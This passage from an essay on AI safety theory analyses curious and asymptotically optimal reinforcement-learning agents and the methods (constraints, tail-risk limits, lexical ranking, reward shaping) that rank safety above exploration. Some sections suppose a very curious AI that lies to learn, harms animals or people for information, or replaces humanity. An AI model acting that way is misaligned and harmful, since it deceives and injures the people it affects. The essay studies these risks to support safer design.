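| 10 hours of repairs | 1 bit | 0.1 bits | Yes |
| 50 hours of repairs | 5 bits | 0.5 bits | Yes |
| Destruction with 1,000 hours left | 100 bits | 10 bits | No |

The robot that wanted the tool stayed out when the damage would have been severe, but a robot that wants only knowledge would go in unless the damage would take away far more of its working life. If repairs were instant, it would accept any amount of damage for the smallest discovery. A pain signal would deter it only if the signal interfered with its learning.

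The agent's curiosity about the room does at least end once it has seen whether the tool is there. After that, it has no reason to keep accepting the same harm.

Others have even less protection, because harming them need not reduce the agent's learning and might increase it. Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar animal. Watching it would provide 10 bits of information, and dissecting it would provide another 50 but kill it. The agent would learn the most, 60 bits, by watching first and dissecting afterwards, so its interest in the living animal only delays the dissection.

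Harm can also be the quickest way to answer a question. An agent that wanted to know how a town copes without electricity could wait for a power cut or cause one. Causing one would usually also give better evidence, because the agent could choose the time and place and compare the town with another that still had power.

### Would it find humanity interesting?

Some people hope that a very curious AI would be safe because it would find people interesting. Elon Musk argued this when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. On this view, a maximally curious AI would want to understand the universe, and a universe with people offers more to understand than one without them.

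The proposal sometimes also uses the phrase "truth-seeking", which can mean something different from curiosity. An AI that gives accurate answers may not want to gather information, and a very curious AI may lie if lying helps it learn. The argument about humanity depends on curiosity, so the knowledge-seeking agent is a good test of that argument.

The argument is partly right. Killing everyone would destroy a great deal of information that the agent could not easily recover, so the agent should be reluctant to do it for the same reason that it avoids traps. *The value of preserving reality*, a post on an online forum, makes the related argument that an agent that finds what it values in its environment should not be hasty, because it might destroy something valuable before discovering it. According to the post, such an agent would not replace complex systems such as humans with simpler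 ones like computer chips "without first analyzing them".

Like the animal, humanity would be safe only until the analysis was finished. A supporter could reply that it never would be, since people keep inventing things and each generation differs from the last. But even an endless source of information can become less worthwhile. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. The total information an agent can expect from $T$ tosses grows roughly like $\log T$, so it has no upper limit. But the agent learns less from each later toss, and it learns about as much from tosses 101 to 1,000 as from tosses 11 to 100. People are far more complicated than coins, but an agent might still reach a point where it would learn less from another century of human history than from something else.

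The comparison with "something else" is probably the most serious problem for the proposal. In a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares says that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. For humanity to be safe, the agent would have to learn more from people than from anything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials. If it could learn 3 bits a day from a city and 5 from a laboratory on the same site, it would build the laboratory.

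The agent might not need many people to study, either. A small group, or detailed records of everyone who had ever lived, might provide most of the information using a fraction of the resources. Soares doesn't prove that something would always be more informative than humanity, and nobody knows what a very capable AI would find most worth studying. But the proposal works only if humanity remains more informative than any alternative for as long as the agent exists, and its supporters have no calculation showing that it would.

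Even if humanity did win, the agent would have no reason to care how people's lives went. It may learn things from people in a famine or a war that it can't learn from contented people. Depending on which taught it more, it might let people live freely, to observe behavior that a laboratory would hide, or it might experiment on some and leave others alone for comparison.

Designers would also have to make an AI that valued knowledge above everything else, and keep that goal intact as the AI became more capable. If they could control its values that precisely, they could make it value people's welfare directly, instead of relying on its curiosity to protect people.

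## Must an agent that is sure to learn the best behaviour run into disaster?

Designers of a reward-seeking agent might reasonably want a guarantee that it will eventually learn the best behaviour, whatever world it is in. In a dangerous world, an agent with that guarantee will almost certainly destroy itself unless something first makes that impossible.

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is called asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version. Let $\mu$ be the agent's actual environment and $h_{<t}$ everything that has happened before step $t$. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the discounted reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect from that point on, rescaled so that it also lies between 0 and 1. $V^*_\mu$ is what the best possible policy could expect from the same point.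 The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might face,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. An agent that made a serious mistake on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever would fail the strong version but could meet the weak one, because its mistakes would take up a shrinking share of its time.

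Both versions compare the agent with an expert who starts from the agent's current position. If the agent is in a trap where every action earns nothing, the expert would earn nothing either, so the gap between them is zero. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee without being safe, but the guarantee doesn't obviously require disaster.

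### Why exploring can never stop

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent whose history completely determines each action can meet the strong version in all computable environments. In their example, an agent chooses between "up", which always earns 0.5, and "down", which earns nothing. To be optimal here, it must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment, which looks the same up to that point, a long enough run of "down" would make every later "down" earn 1. The agent never finds this out, so it is not optimal there.

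An agent that sometimes acts at random can avoid this problem. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores less and less often but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. This schedule isn't enough for every environment. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will explore it only once on average, however long it runs, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

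*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, that does explore enough. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes goes on an "expedition", a plan of $m$ steps chosen to gain as much information as possible. At each step, its probability of following a particular expedition is

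$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; c\,I_m\right\}$$

where $I_m$ is the information it expected from the expedition at the outset, and $c$ is a constant that designers choose. The more Inq expects to learn, the likelier it is to explore, up to a ceiling that is lower for longer expeditions. It also keeps some chance of continuing an expedition it has already begun. Otherwise it might never complete a long one.

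Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. As this happens, it becomes able to predict the results of any course of action accurately enough to choose the best one. The proof requires that Inq doesn't become more and more far-sighted, which ordinary discounting ensures.

Inq measures information as the knowledge-seeking agents do, but it lacks their reason to avoid traps, because it scores each expedition only by what it will learn before the expedition ends. A three-step expedition into a pit can score well even if Inq could never learn anything afterwards.

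### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved that every agent with the guarantee faces this danger. Their theorem applies to any event, meaning any condition on the agent's whole history, such as "the agent is destroyed", so they leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be a computable plan, a type of situation that a program could recognise, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon$ above zero. The situation must recur forever, and following the plan for $k$ steps from it must cause the event with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible". An agent is incapacitated when its own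 destruction becomes inaccessible.

This is an unusual meaning of "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues point out that a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ordinary ability, and that even a pen gives someone the capacity for self-harm. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. It also doesn't suit an agent that has made itself invulnerable, although such an agent would meet the definition. An agent in the physical world would find it hard to become invulnerable without giving up most of what it can do.

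The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill almost all of the future that counts towards the value.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If that event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. For a weakly optimal agent, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or the opportunities to cause it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

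### The lever

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 for each day of ordinary work, and there is an unmarked lever beside its workbench. Each pull of the lever takes up a day, brings no reward, and has a 1-in-100 chance of destroying the robot. The robot doesn't know what the lever does, and for all it can tell, pulling it might bring some lasting benefit.

Suppose the robot survives 20 pulls and then gives up on the lever for good. Now imagine an identical world, except that the 21st pull brings a reward of 1 every day from then on. The robot has seen the same things in both worlds, so it would give up in the second one too. It would then keep earning 0.5 a day, when one more pull would have earned it nearly twice as much in the long run. That gap would never close, so the robot would not be asymptotically optimal.

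The same argument works for 200 pulls or 2 million, because there is always another possible world in which the next pull brings the reward. A robot with the guarantee can therefore never stop pulling. Its chance of surviving $n$ pulls is $0.99^n$, which falls below a half after 69 pulls, below 1 per cent after 459, and to zero over an unlimited number.

Cohen and colleagues call the general version the Try Everything Lemma. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often. If each attempt at one of those plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one attempt will eventually do so.

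The argument needs the No Heaven Assumption because it depends on a gap between the reward the robot already gets and the reward the lever might bring. If the robot's ordinary work already earned it nearly 1 a day forever, even the best possible lever could add almost nothing, and the robot could safely ignore it. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents they reviewed, including Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

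### How soon does it happen?

The theorem doesn't limit how long the disaster can take, so a mathematically certain disaster may be too far off to matter in practice. If the robot pulls the lever with probability $1/t$ on day $t$, the chance that it has destroyed itself stays below a half for more than $10^{29}$ days. The universe is less than $10^{13}$ days old.

Disaster can also come quickly. Cohen and colleagues tested simplified versions of Inq and two other asymptotically optimal designs on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 simulations, the agents kept exploring unfamiliar squares until they fell into the traps, which happened within the length of an ordinary experiment. Real traps may be much rarer.

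No one can build an agent to which the strong theorem applies in full because, as the paper on Inq points out, no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. But the lever argument requires far fewer environments. It works for any agent that has the optimality guarantee over a collection that includes, for every $n$, an environment in which the $n$th pull produces a reward.

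### How a reward maximiser gets away

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bayesian reward maximiser, because it may stop exploring. Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* proves that AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser described earlier, can behave suboptimally. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof works mainly by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

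Cohen and colleagues give another example with a lever, this one harmless. Ordinary work earns a reward of 0.5 a day. Pulling the lever earns nothing before some unknown day and 1 per pull from that day on. The robot initially assigns a probability of one half to the lever never giving a reward and one quarter to it giving rewards from the first day. The remaining quarter covers later starting days, with less probability for each. The discount factor is 0.9.

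At first, the robot should try the lever. If it never does, its value is 0.5. If it pulls once on the first day, and keeps pulling only if that works, its value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Now suppose the robot pulls it on day 100 and still earns nothing. That rules out every starting day up to then and raises the probability that the lever never pays to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Even if one more pull were sure to reveal a benefit whenever there was one to find, its value would be at most

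$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is below 0.5, so the robot never tries again. If the lever starts giving reward on day 150, the robot will get half the reward it could have had for the rest of its existence. Given its probabilities, it still made the right choice each time. It stopped because the value of the information it could gain had fallen below the reward it would lose by trying the lever.

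Thompson sampling, an older method, uses the same kind of beliefs but acts on them differently. The agent picks one possible environment at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as though that environment were real. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between such an agent and the best policy goes to zero.

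Suppose a robot gives its lever a 99 per cent chance of destroying the robot at once and a 1 per cent chance of bringing a reward of 1 forever. A reward maximiser values pulling the lever at 0.01 and ordinary work at 0.5, so it leaves the lever alone. A robot using Thompson sampling pulls the lever whenever it draws the environment in which the lever brings the reward, which is about once in every hundred draws.

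### A fear that nothing can correct

A Bayesian agent's caution is only as good as its initial beliefs, and Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly those beliefs can mislead it. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, but sends the agent to "hell", where it receives zero reward forever, if it ever deviates.

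Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of 10/11. Departing from the routine can then be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent will stick to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it, even if another way of behaving would earn 0.9. It can't learn otherwise from experience, because the feared world and the normal one look the same unless it leaves the routine. Similarly, an agent in the chronic-pain model described earlier may never learn that an injury has healed if it avoids testing it.

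Leike and Hutter show that this fear can keep an agent on any option, even a poor one, whose expected rewards stay above some minimum. In a prediction task, the agent could settle for getting one answer in three right when random guessing would get half right. They constructed these priors to prove a point and say that designers should regard them as unnatural. A robot's designers could easily create a milder version by accident, for instance by overestimating how often unfamiliar machines explode.

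Stopping exploration also doesn't make the agent safe. A robot that starts out too optimistic about a deadly lever may pull it on the first day. A Bayesian agent that gives up the guarantee is free to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Leike and Hutter had already questioned whether even the weak version of the guarantee was a good goal. They noted that BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

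### When every mistake can be undone

The theorem does not apply to most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning because they assume ergodicity, which rules out traps. Cohen and colleagues define ergodicity to mean that the agent can reach every state from every other state with probability 1 under a suitable policy, so the robot could pull any lever any number of times.

Guarantees about regret need an assumption like this because regret counts everything the agent has lost since the beginning. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of zero at every step. The agent has to choose a door immediately and can't go back. Whatever rule it uses, at least one arrangement of the doors gives it at least an even chance of picking the wrong one. In that arrangement, its average loss after 1,000 steps is at least 500, and the loss keeps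 growing at the same rate.

Leike and colleagues therefore needed a recoverability assumption to prove that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, and they describe the assumption as unavoidable. It is roughly that early mistakes don't permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, because it doesn't count what the agent has already lost. Cohen and colleagues' result is surprising because even this weaker requirement ruins the agent.

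The assumption that every mistake is reversible is accurate for a video game that restarts after each death, and for a simulator that designers can reset. Cohen and colleagues object that when the assumption is wrong, an algorithm built on it may fail catastrophically, because nothing in its design makes it treat irreversible mistakes differently. By comparison, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise usually performs only slightly worse with another.

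### Must an agent do well in every possible world?

Critics can reject the requirement that leads to disaster, which is that the agent do well in every computable environment. These environments include worlds where the laws of physics change next week and worlds where the millionth pull of a lever brings paradise. An agent that has to do well in all of them can never dismiss any of them. People routinely dismiss such possibilities, apparently without harm.

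A smaller class of environments can make the guarantee much safer. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. If the robot considers only the possibilities that its lever gives a reward on the first pull, the second, the third or never, it can stop after three pulls. If each pull carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of destroying the robot, the total risk is about 3 per cent. But the designers have to know that the real environment is one of these four, because a robot that stops after three pulls will never discover a reward that comes on the fourth.

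Cohen and colleagues chose the broad class because they wanted a result about advanced agents in the real world, which the small, fully observable models used in most of the theory don't fit. They also recognise that people don't meet the demand. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

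The critics seem right that nobody should want an agent to keep testing possibilities like that. The theorem is a good reason to stop demanding that an agent be sure to learn the best behaviour, but it doesn't imply that capable agents will destroy themselves. Lattimore and Hutter had themselves suggested looking for a weaker but still useful standard. In Cohen and colleagues' proposal, the agent leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor eventually.

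### What the theorem means for avoiding harm

The theorem covers any event, including harm to others. If each pull of the lever had a one-in-a-hundred chance of injuring someone in the next room, a robot with the guarantee would eventually injure someone, unless it lost the ability to do so. It might also go on pulling afterwards, because the injury would not disable the robot.

Adding a penalty for the injury doesn't remove the problem. Designers can rescale any bounded mixture of rewards and penalties to lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem still applies. A larger penalty makes a pull look worse on the evidence so far, but the robot still can't rule out a world in which one more pull would make up for all the harm.

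An agent can't be sure to learn the best behaviour and also strictly avoid unknown danger. Suppose a lever brings either lasting benefit or ruin, and a robot can only find out which by pulling it. If the robot never pulls the lever, it fails to learn the best behaviour when the lever is beneficial, and if it does pull, it destroys itself when the lever is ruinous. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the robot has no evidence to reason from. The conflict disappears if the robot can find out safely, for example from a manual or through a window into the machinery.

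Ranking harm avoidance above everything else resolves the conflict by giving up the guarantee of learning the best behaviour, so the robot may earn 0.5 a day forever when it could have earned 1. A limit on harm can allow some exploration, but it has to cover the robot's whole existence, because a limit of 1 per cent per pull would permit endless pulls. With a lifetime limit of 5 per cent, the robot could pull the lever five times, so it would never discover a reward that came only on the sixth pull.

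## How can designers rank exploration below safety?

Even with a limit on harm, a curiosity bonus still gives an agent a reason to push against that limit, so designers need a method that enforces it however large the bonus is. We will assume for now that designers can measure harm and that the agent can learn how likely harm is.

### A price that adjusts itself

Eitan Altman set out the constrained Markov decision process, which caps expected harm at a limit $d$, in a 1999 book of that name. Let $J(\pi)$ now stand for everything the agent expects to be rewarded for, including any curiosity bonus. Designers usually turn this into a problem without a limit, in the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives:

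$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, is how much each unit of harm lowers a policy's score. Designers set the limit on harm and training finds $\lambda$, whereas in a weighted sum they fix the weight on harm and accept whatever harm results. If a policy exceeds the limit, a higher $\lambda$ lowers its score, and $\lambda$ can rise without bound. If a policy stays below the limit, $\lambda$ can fall to zero.

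In the severe version of the robot's room, entering adds 4 to the task reward and causes 10 in expected damage. If the designers cap expected damage at 5 instead of subtracting damage from the reward, the best policy is to enter half the time. The robot will mix entering and staying out only if both score the same, so the multiplier $\lambda$ on damage must satisfy $4 = 10\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 0.4$.

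Adding a curiosity bonus of 12 for entering raises the gain to 16 and the multiplier to 1.6, but the robot still enters half the time.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gained by entering | 4 | 16 |
| Expected damage from entering | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplier | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Share of occasions on which the robot enters | One half | One half |
| Expected damage overall | 5 | 5 |

A bonus of 1,000 would raise the multiplier to 100.4 and change nothing else. But with a fixed penalty weight of 1, adding the bonus of 12 would change the robot's behavior from never entering to always entering.

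The multiplier also measures how much the agent would gain from a looser limit. Raising the cap from 5 to 6 would let the robot enter 60 per cent of the time and gain 0.4 without the bonus or 1.6 with it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly interprets a high multiplier as a sign that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce harm.

A cap isn't always stricter than a penalty, though. Without the bonus, the fixed penalty kept the robot out altogether, while the cap lets it enter half the time. Designers who want it to stay out have to set the cap at zero.

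### How training finds the price

If designers have a complete model of a small environment, they can compute the best policy directly. Otherwise the agent learns its policy and the multiplier together, in a loop. It acts for a while, measures its average harm $\hat J_{\text{harm}}$, and adjusts its policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times harm. It then updates the multiplier by a rule that *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives in this form:

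$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\hat J_{\text{harm}} - d)\big\}$$

The step size $\kappa$ controls how fast the penalty weight changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) says that, with unlimited data, this approach is guaranteed to reach the best policy within the limit.

Before that, the agent can do a lot of harm, and a curiosity bonus increases it. Suppose the robot starts with a multiplier of zero and a step size of 0.05, and in each round of training it takes whichever action scores best under the current multiplier. Entering causes 10 in expected damage, which is 5 over the cap, so each round of entering raises the multiplier by 0.25. Without the bonus, the robot enters for two rounds, until the multiplier passes 0.4, and then stays out. A bonus of 12 raises that threshold to 1.6, so the robot enters for seven rounds.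 The final limit is the same in both cases, but the bonus leads to five more rounds of damage.

After that, the multiplier rises and falls. A round of staying out lowers it by 0.25, so the robot goes back in, which raises it again. The robot enters in half the rounds, as it should, but if the designers stop training at the wrong moment, they may keep a policy that always enters. A real learner changes its policy more gradually, which makes the swings smaller but may not remove them.

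A larger step would make the multiplier respond to harm sooner but widen the swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) addresses this with a method from control engineering. Its multiplier responds to the accumulated excess, as above, but also to the size of the present excess and how quickly harm is rising. The multiplier can therefore start to increase while harm is still rising toward the limit, and jump as soon as harm exceeds it.

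### Averages hide disasters

A robot that enters the severe room half the time suffers no damage in 95 per cent of runs and damage of 100 in the other 5 per cent. Its expected damage is 5, which is within the cap, even though the damage in the bad runs is twenty times the cap. A limit on average harm allows this because a small chance of disaster can have the same average as minor wear on every run.

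Designers can instead limit the worst outcomes, which form the tail of the distribution. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2017 method that works with two such limits. One, on the value-at-risk, restricts how often harm may exceed a chosen amount. If damage may exceed 50 in no more than 1 per cent of runs, the robot can enter one time in ten. This limit does not depend on how far the damage exceeds 50, so the robot could enter just as often if the damage were 10,000.

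The other limit is on the conditional value-at-risk, the average harm in the worst few per cent of runs. If the average over the worst 5 per cent must not exceed 5, the robot can enter only one time in 40. If the damage were 10,000, it could enter only one time in 4,000. This limit seems better when some harms are far worse than others, although the agent needs a great deal of experience to estimate such rare outcomes.

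A tail limit makes the robot enter the severe room less often, but each time it does, it still runs a one-in-ten risk of severe damage. A limit that applies to every run rules this out. Sauté, a method from 2022, treats the limit as a budget and adds the remaining amount to the agent's observations. With a budget of 25, a robot could have five scrapes that cause 5 units of damage each, and would then have to avoid any more. It could never enter the severe room, because a single accident there would cause four times as much damage as the whole budget allows.

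Taken literally, a limit that applies to every run would often forbid every option. A robot that crosses a corridor has a tiny chance of falling down the stairs, and so does one that stands still while people walk past. So designers have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

An average can also hide differences between situations. Suppose half of all runs start beside the severe room and half start beside a harmless one. The robot could enter the severe room on every run that starts beside it and still meet the cap of 5, because the harmless runs would bring the average down. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) applies the limit to each state separately, with a multiplier for each state instead of one for the whole policy. The robot could then enter the severe room on at most half of the runs that start beside it.

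### Putting harm first

Under lexical priority, an agent uses a lower goal only to choose between actions that tie on the higher ones, so designers don't have to set a penalty for harm or a limit on it. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early learning algorithm for ranked goals in 1998, and Skalse and colleagues later generalised it. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a separate estimate of how well each action serves each goal and applies the ranking every time it chooses an action. Designers could rank avoiding harm first, the task second and curiosity last.

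This keeps the robot out of even the mild room, although entering would have a net value of +2. No bonus can change this, because the robot rejects the room before it would compare bonuses.

Strict ranking can leave curiosity with almost no influence. Suppose one corridor carries a 0.10 per cent chance of a scrape and another carries 0.11 per cent. The robot will always take the first, however much it could learn from the second. Even if the two corridors were equally safe, noise would make its safety estimates differ slightly, and it would choose based on that difference.

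Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance $\tau$. The agent keeps every action whose value for the first goal is within $\tau$ of the best, and the 1998 algorithm is the special case in which $\tau$ is zero. With a tolerance of 3, the robot may enter the mild room, because the expected damage is only 2 more than if it stays out. It then compares the task rewards and goes in. It may not enter the severe room, however large the bonus, because the expected damage is 10 more.

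The tolerance is relative to the safest action available. If that action causes 4 in damage, a tolerance of 3 allows up to 7, whereas no action would meet a cap of 3. A fixed threshold is a compromise between the two. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with such rankings, in which all options that meet the threshold count as equally good for the higher-priority goal. With a threshold of 3, the robot could choose freely among options that cause up to 3 in expected damage. If there were none, it would take the least harmful option.

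Small tolerances can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total shortfall on the first goal can be as large as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 300. If a robot found and entered a new mild room at every step, its discounted damage would total 200, even though no single decision added more than 2. Designers who want to bound lifetime harm need a much smaller tolerance, or a cap on the total as well.

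The methods treat the robot's two rooms very differently.

| Rule | Mild room | Severe room | Severe room with a bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a fixed weight of 1 | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
| Average damage of at most 5 | Enters | Enters half the time | Enters half the time |
| Average of at most 5 in the worst 5% of runs | Enters one time in 8 | Enters one time in 40 | Enters one time in 40 |
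| Damage of at most 5 in every run | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Strict ranking | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Ranking with a tolerance of 3 | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |

Only the fixed penalty lets the bonus change what the robot does. The other rules allow different amounts of exploring, depending on the limit the designers chose.

Skalse and colleagues compared their ranked learners with three methods that use limits, running each ten times in three simulated environments. In one, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region. All the ranked learners became quite safe there, and one earned the most reward among the safer methods. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten, that same learner was the safest but earned no reward, as one would expect if every route to the goal carries some risk.

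The third environment was a road junction with dense traffic. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions, and all crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. The ranked learners still got better at reaching their destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. But a real car shouldn't keep heading for its destination when it can't avoid collisions. An agent that can't tell its options apart on safety chooses between them by the next goal in its ranking, so designers may need a separate rule that makes it stop when even its safest option is too dangerous.

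### A softer ranking

Al-Husaini and Rolf tested a compromise in which a goal's priority depends on how well the agent is already doing on it. Their agent maximises

$$-\sum_k \exp\big(-(V_k - c_k)\big)$$

where $V_k$ is the total reward it expects for goal $k$, and designers give a larger constant $c_k$ to the goals they consider more important. They set the constant to 5 for the agent's energy and health and to 0 for curiosity.

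Suppose an agent expects a total of 2 for health and 2 for curiosity. A small gain in health then counts about 148 times as much as an equal gain in curiosity. The agent would give up less than 0.01 units of health no matter how much novelty it got in return, because the curiosity term can never rise above zero. If it expects 9 for health instead, a small gain in curiosity counts about seven times as much as an equal gain in health, and the agent could let its health fall to about 6.9 in exchange for enough novelty.

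Al-Husaini and Rolf compared this agent with one that used an ordinary weighted sum, in two grids where some squares restored energy or health and others reduced them. They ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps. The weighted-sum agent explored too much, took unnecessary risks and tended to abandon its own upkeep. The other agent explored reliably and stayed in good condition.

The rule makes sense for a battery, since a fully charged robot can wander safely. It is a poor fit for harm to other people, because a robot with a good safety record would treat that record as a reason to explore more freely, and a long run without accidents should not make the next one acceptable.

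### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also leave the safety goal as it is and change the bonus so that it can't alter the agent's final behaviour. The oldest way is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Designers assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

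Suppose the unexplored room has a potential of 12, everywhere else has a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. The robot gains 12 when it goes in and loses 12 when it comes out. These cancel over a complete trip, so the severe room is still worth −6 and the best policy is still to stay out. The designers must also set the potential to zero when a run ends, or the robot could keep the 12 by finishing inside the room.

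Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they are never subtracted later and they depend on the agent's whole history. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about visit counts, prediction errors and random network distillation, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes it about two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD. All of these bonuses can change which policy is best.

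Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert such bonuses and proved that the conversion leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Roughly, the agent collects its bonuses as usual and then loses all of them at the last step of the run. In two small grid environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

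With discounting, the final deduction has to be larger than the bonuses it cancels, because it comes later. If the robot earns 12 at the first step and the discount factor is 0.99, the deduction is about 20 in a run of 50 steps and about 275,000 in a run of 1,000. A learner would struggle with a reward that large. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents the method's successor, which drops one of the conditions on the correction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* says that this change keeps the successor practical in long games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same review describes a 2025 approach that assigns potentials to what the agent knows instead of where it is.

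*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) claims that an agent can't "hack" a converted bonus once it has settled on the best policy. But until the robot has learned to expect the deduction, it will still enter the severe room for the 12 units it gets at the door. If the robot works continuously, there is also no last step at which those units are deducted.

The conversion can't make an agent safer than it would be without a bonus. If the tool were worth 3,000, the robot would still go in to get it. But designers can combine the conversion with a cap. Once the robot expects the deduction, the pressure on the cap falls to what the task alone creates, and the multiplier falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

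### Curiosity on condition

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, used a constraint to protect the task from the bonus. Their method is called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation, or EIPO. It maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy could:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{task+bonus}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

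In effect, this ranks the task first and curiosity second. Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the standard. A multiplier $\alpha$ raises the weight on task reward from 1 to $1+\alpha$. EIPO increases $\alpha$ when the curious policy earns less task reward than the second policy, and decreases it when the curious policy earns more, because curiosity is then evidently helping.

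Suppose damage still counts as a penalty within the robot's task reward. Entering the severe room then has a task value of −6 and a bonus of 12. A multiplier of 1 doubles the −6 to −12, which cancels the bonus, and any higher multiplier keeps the robot out.

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new places each time. An agent with an ordinary bonus kept visiting the dots. With EIPO, the multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was looking for the goal, and rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found it.

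They then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with random network distillation as the bonus. They measured the probability that one method would beat another, where 0.5 means no difference. An agent with the ordinary bonus beat an agent without one with a probability of 0.49, so on average the bonus gave no advantage. With EIPO the probability was 0.65. EIPO also beat a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59, which suggests that the right amount of curiosity varies from game to game and that a fixed schedule is a poor way to set it.

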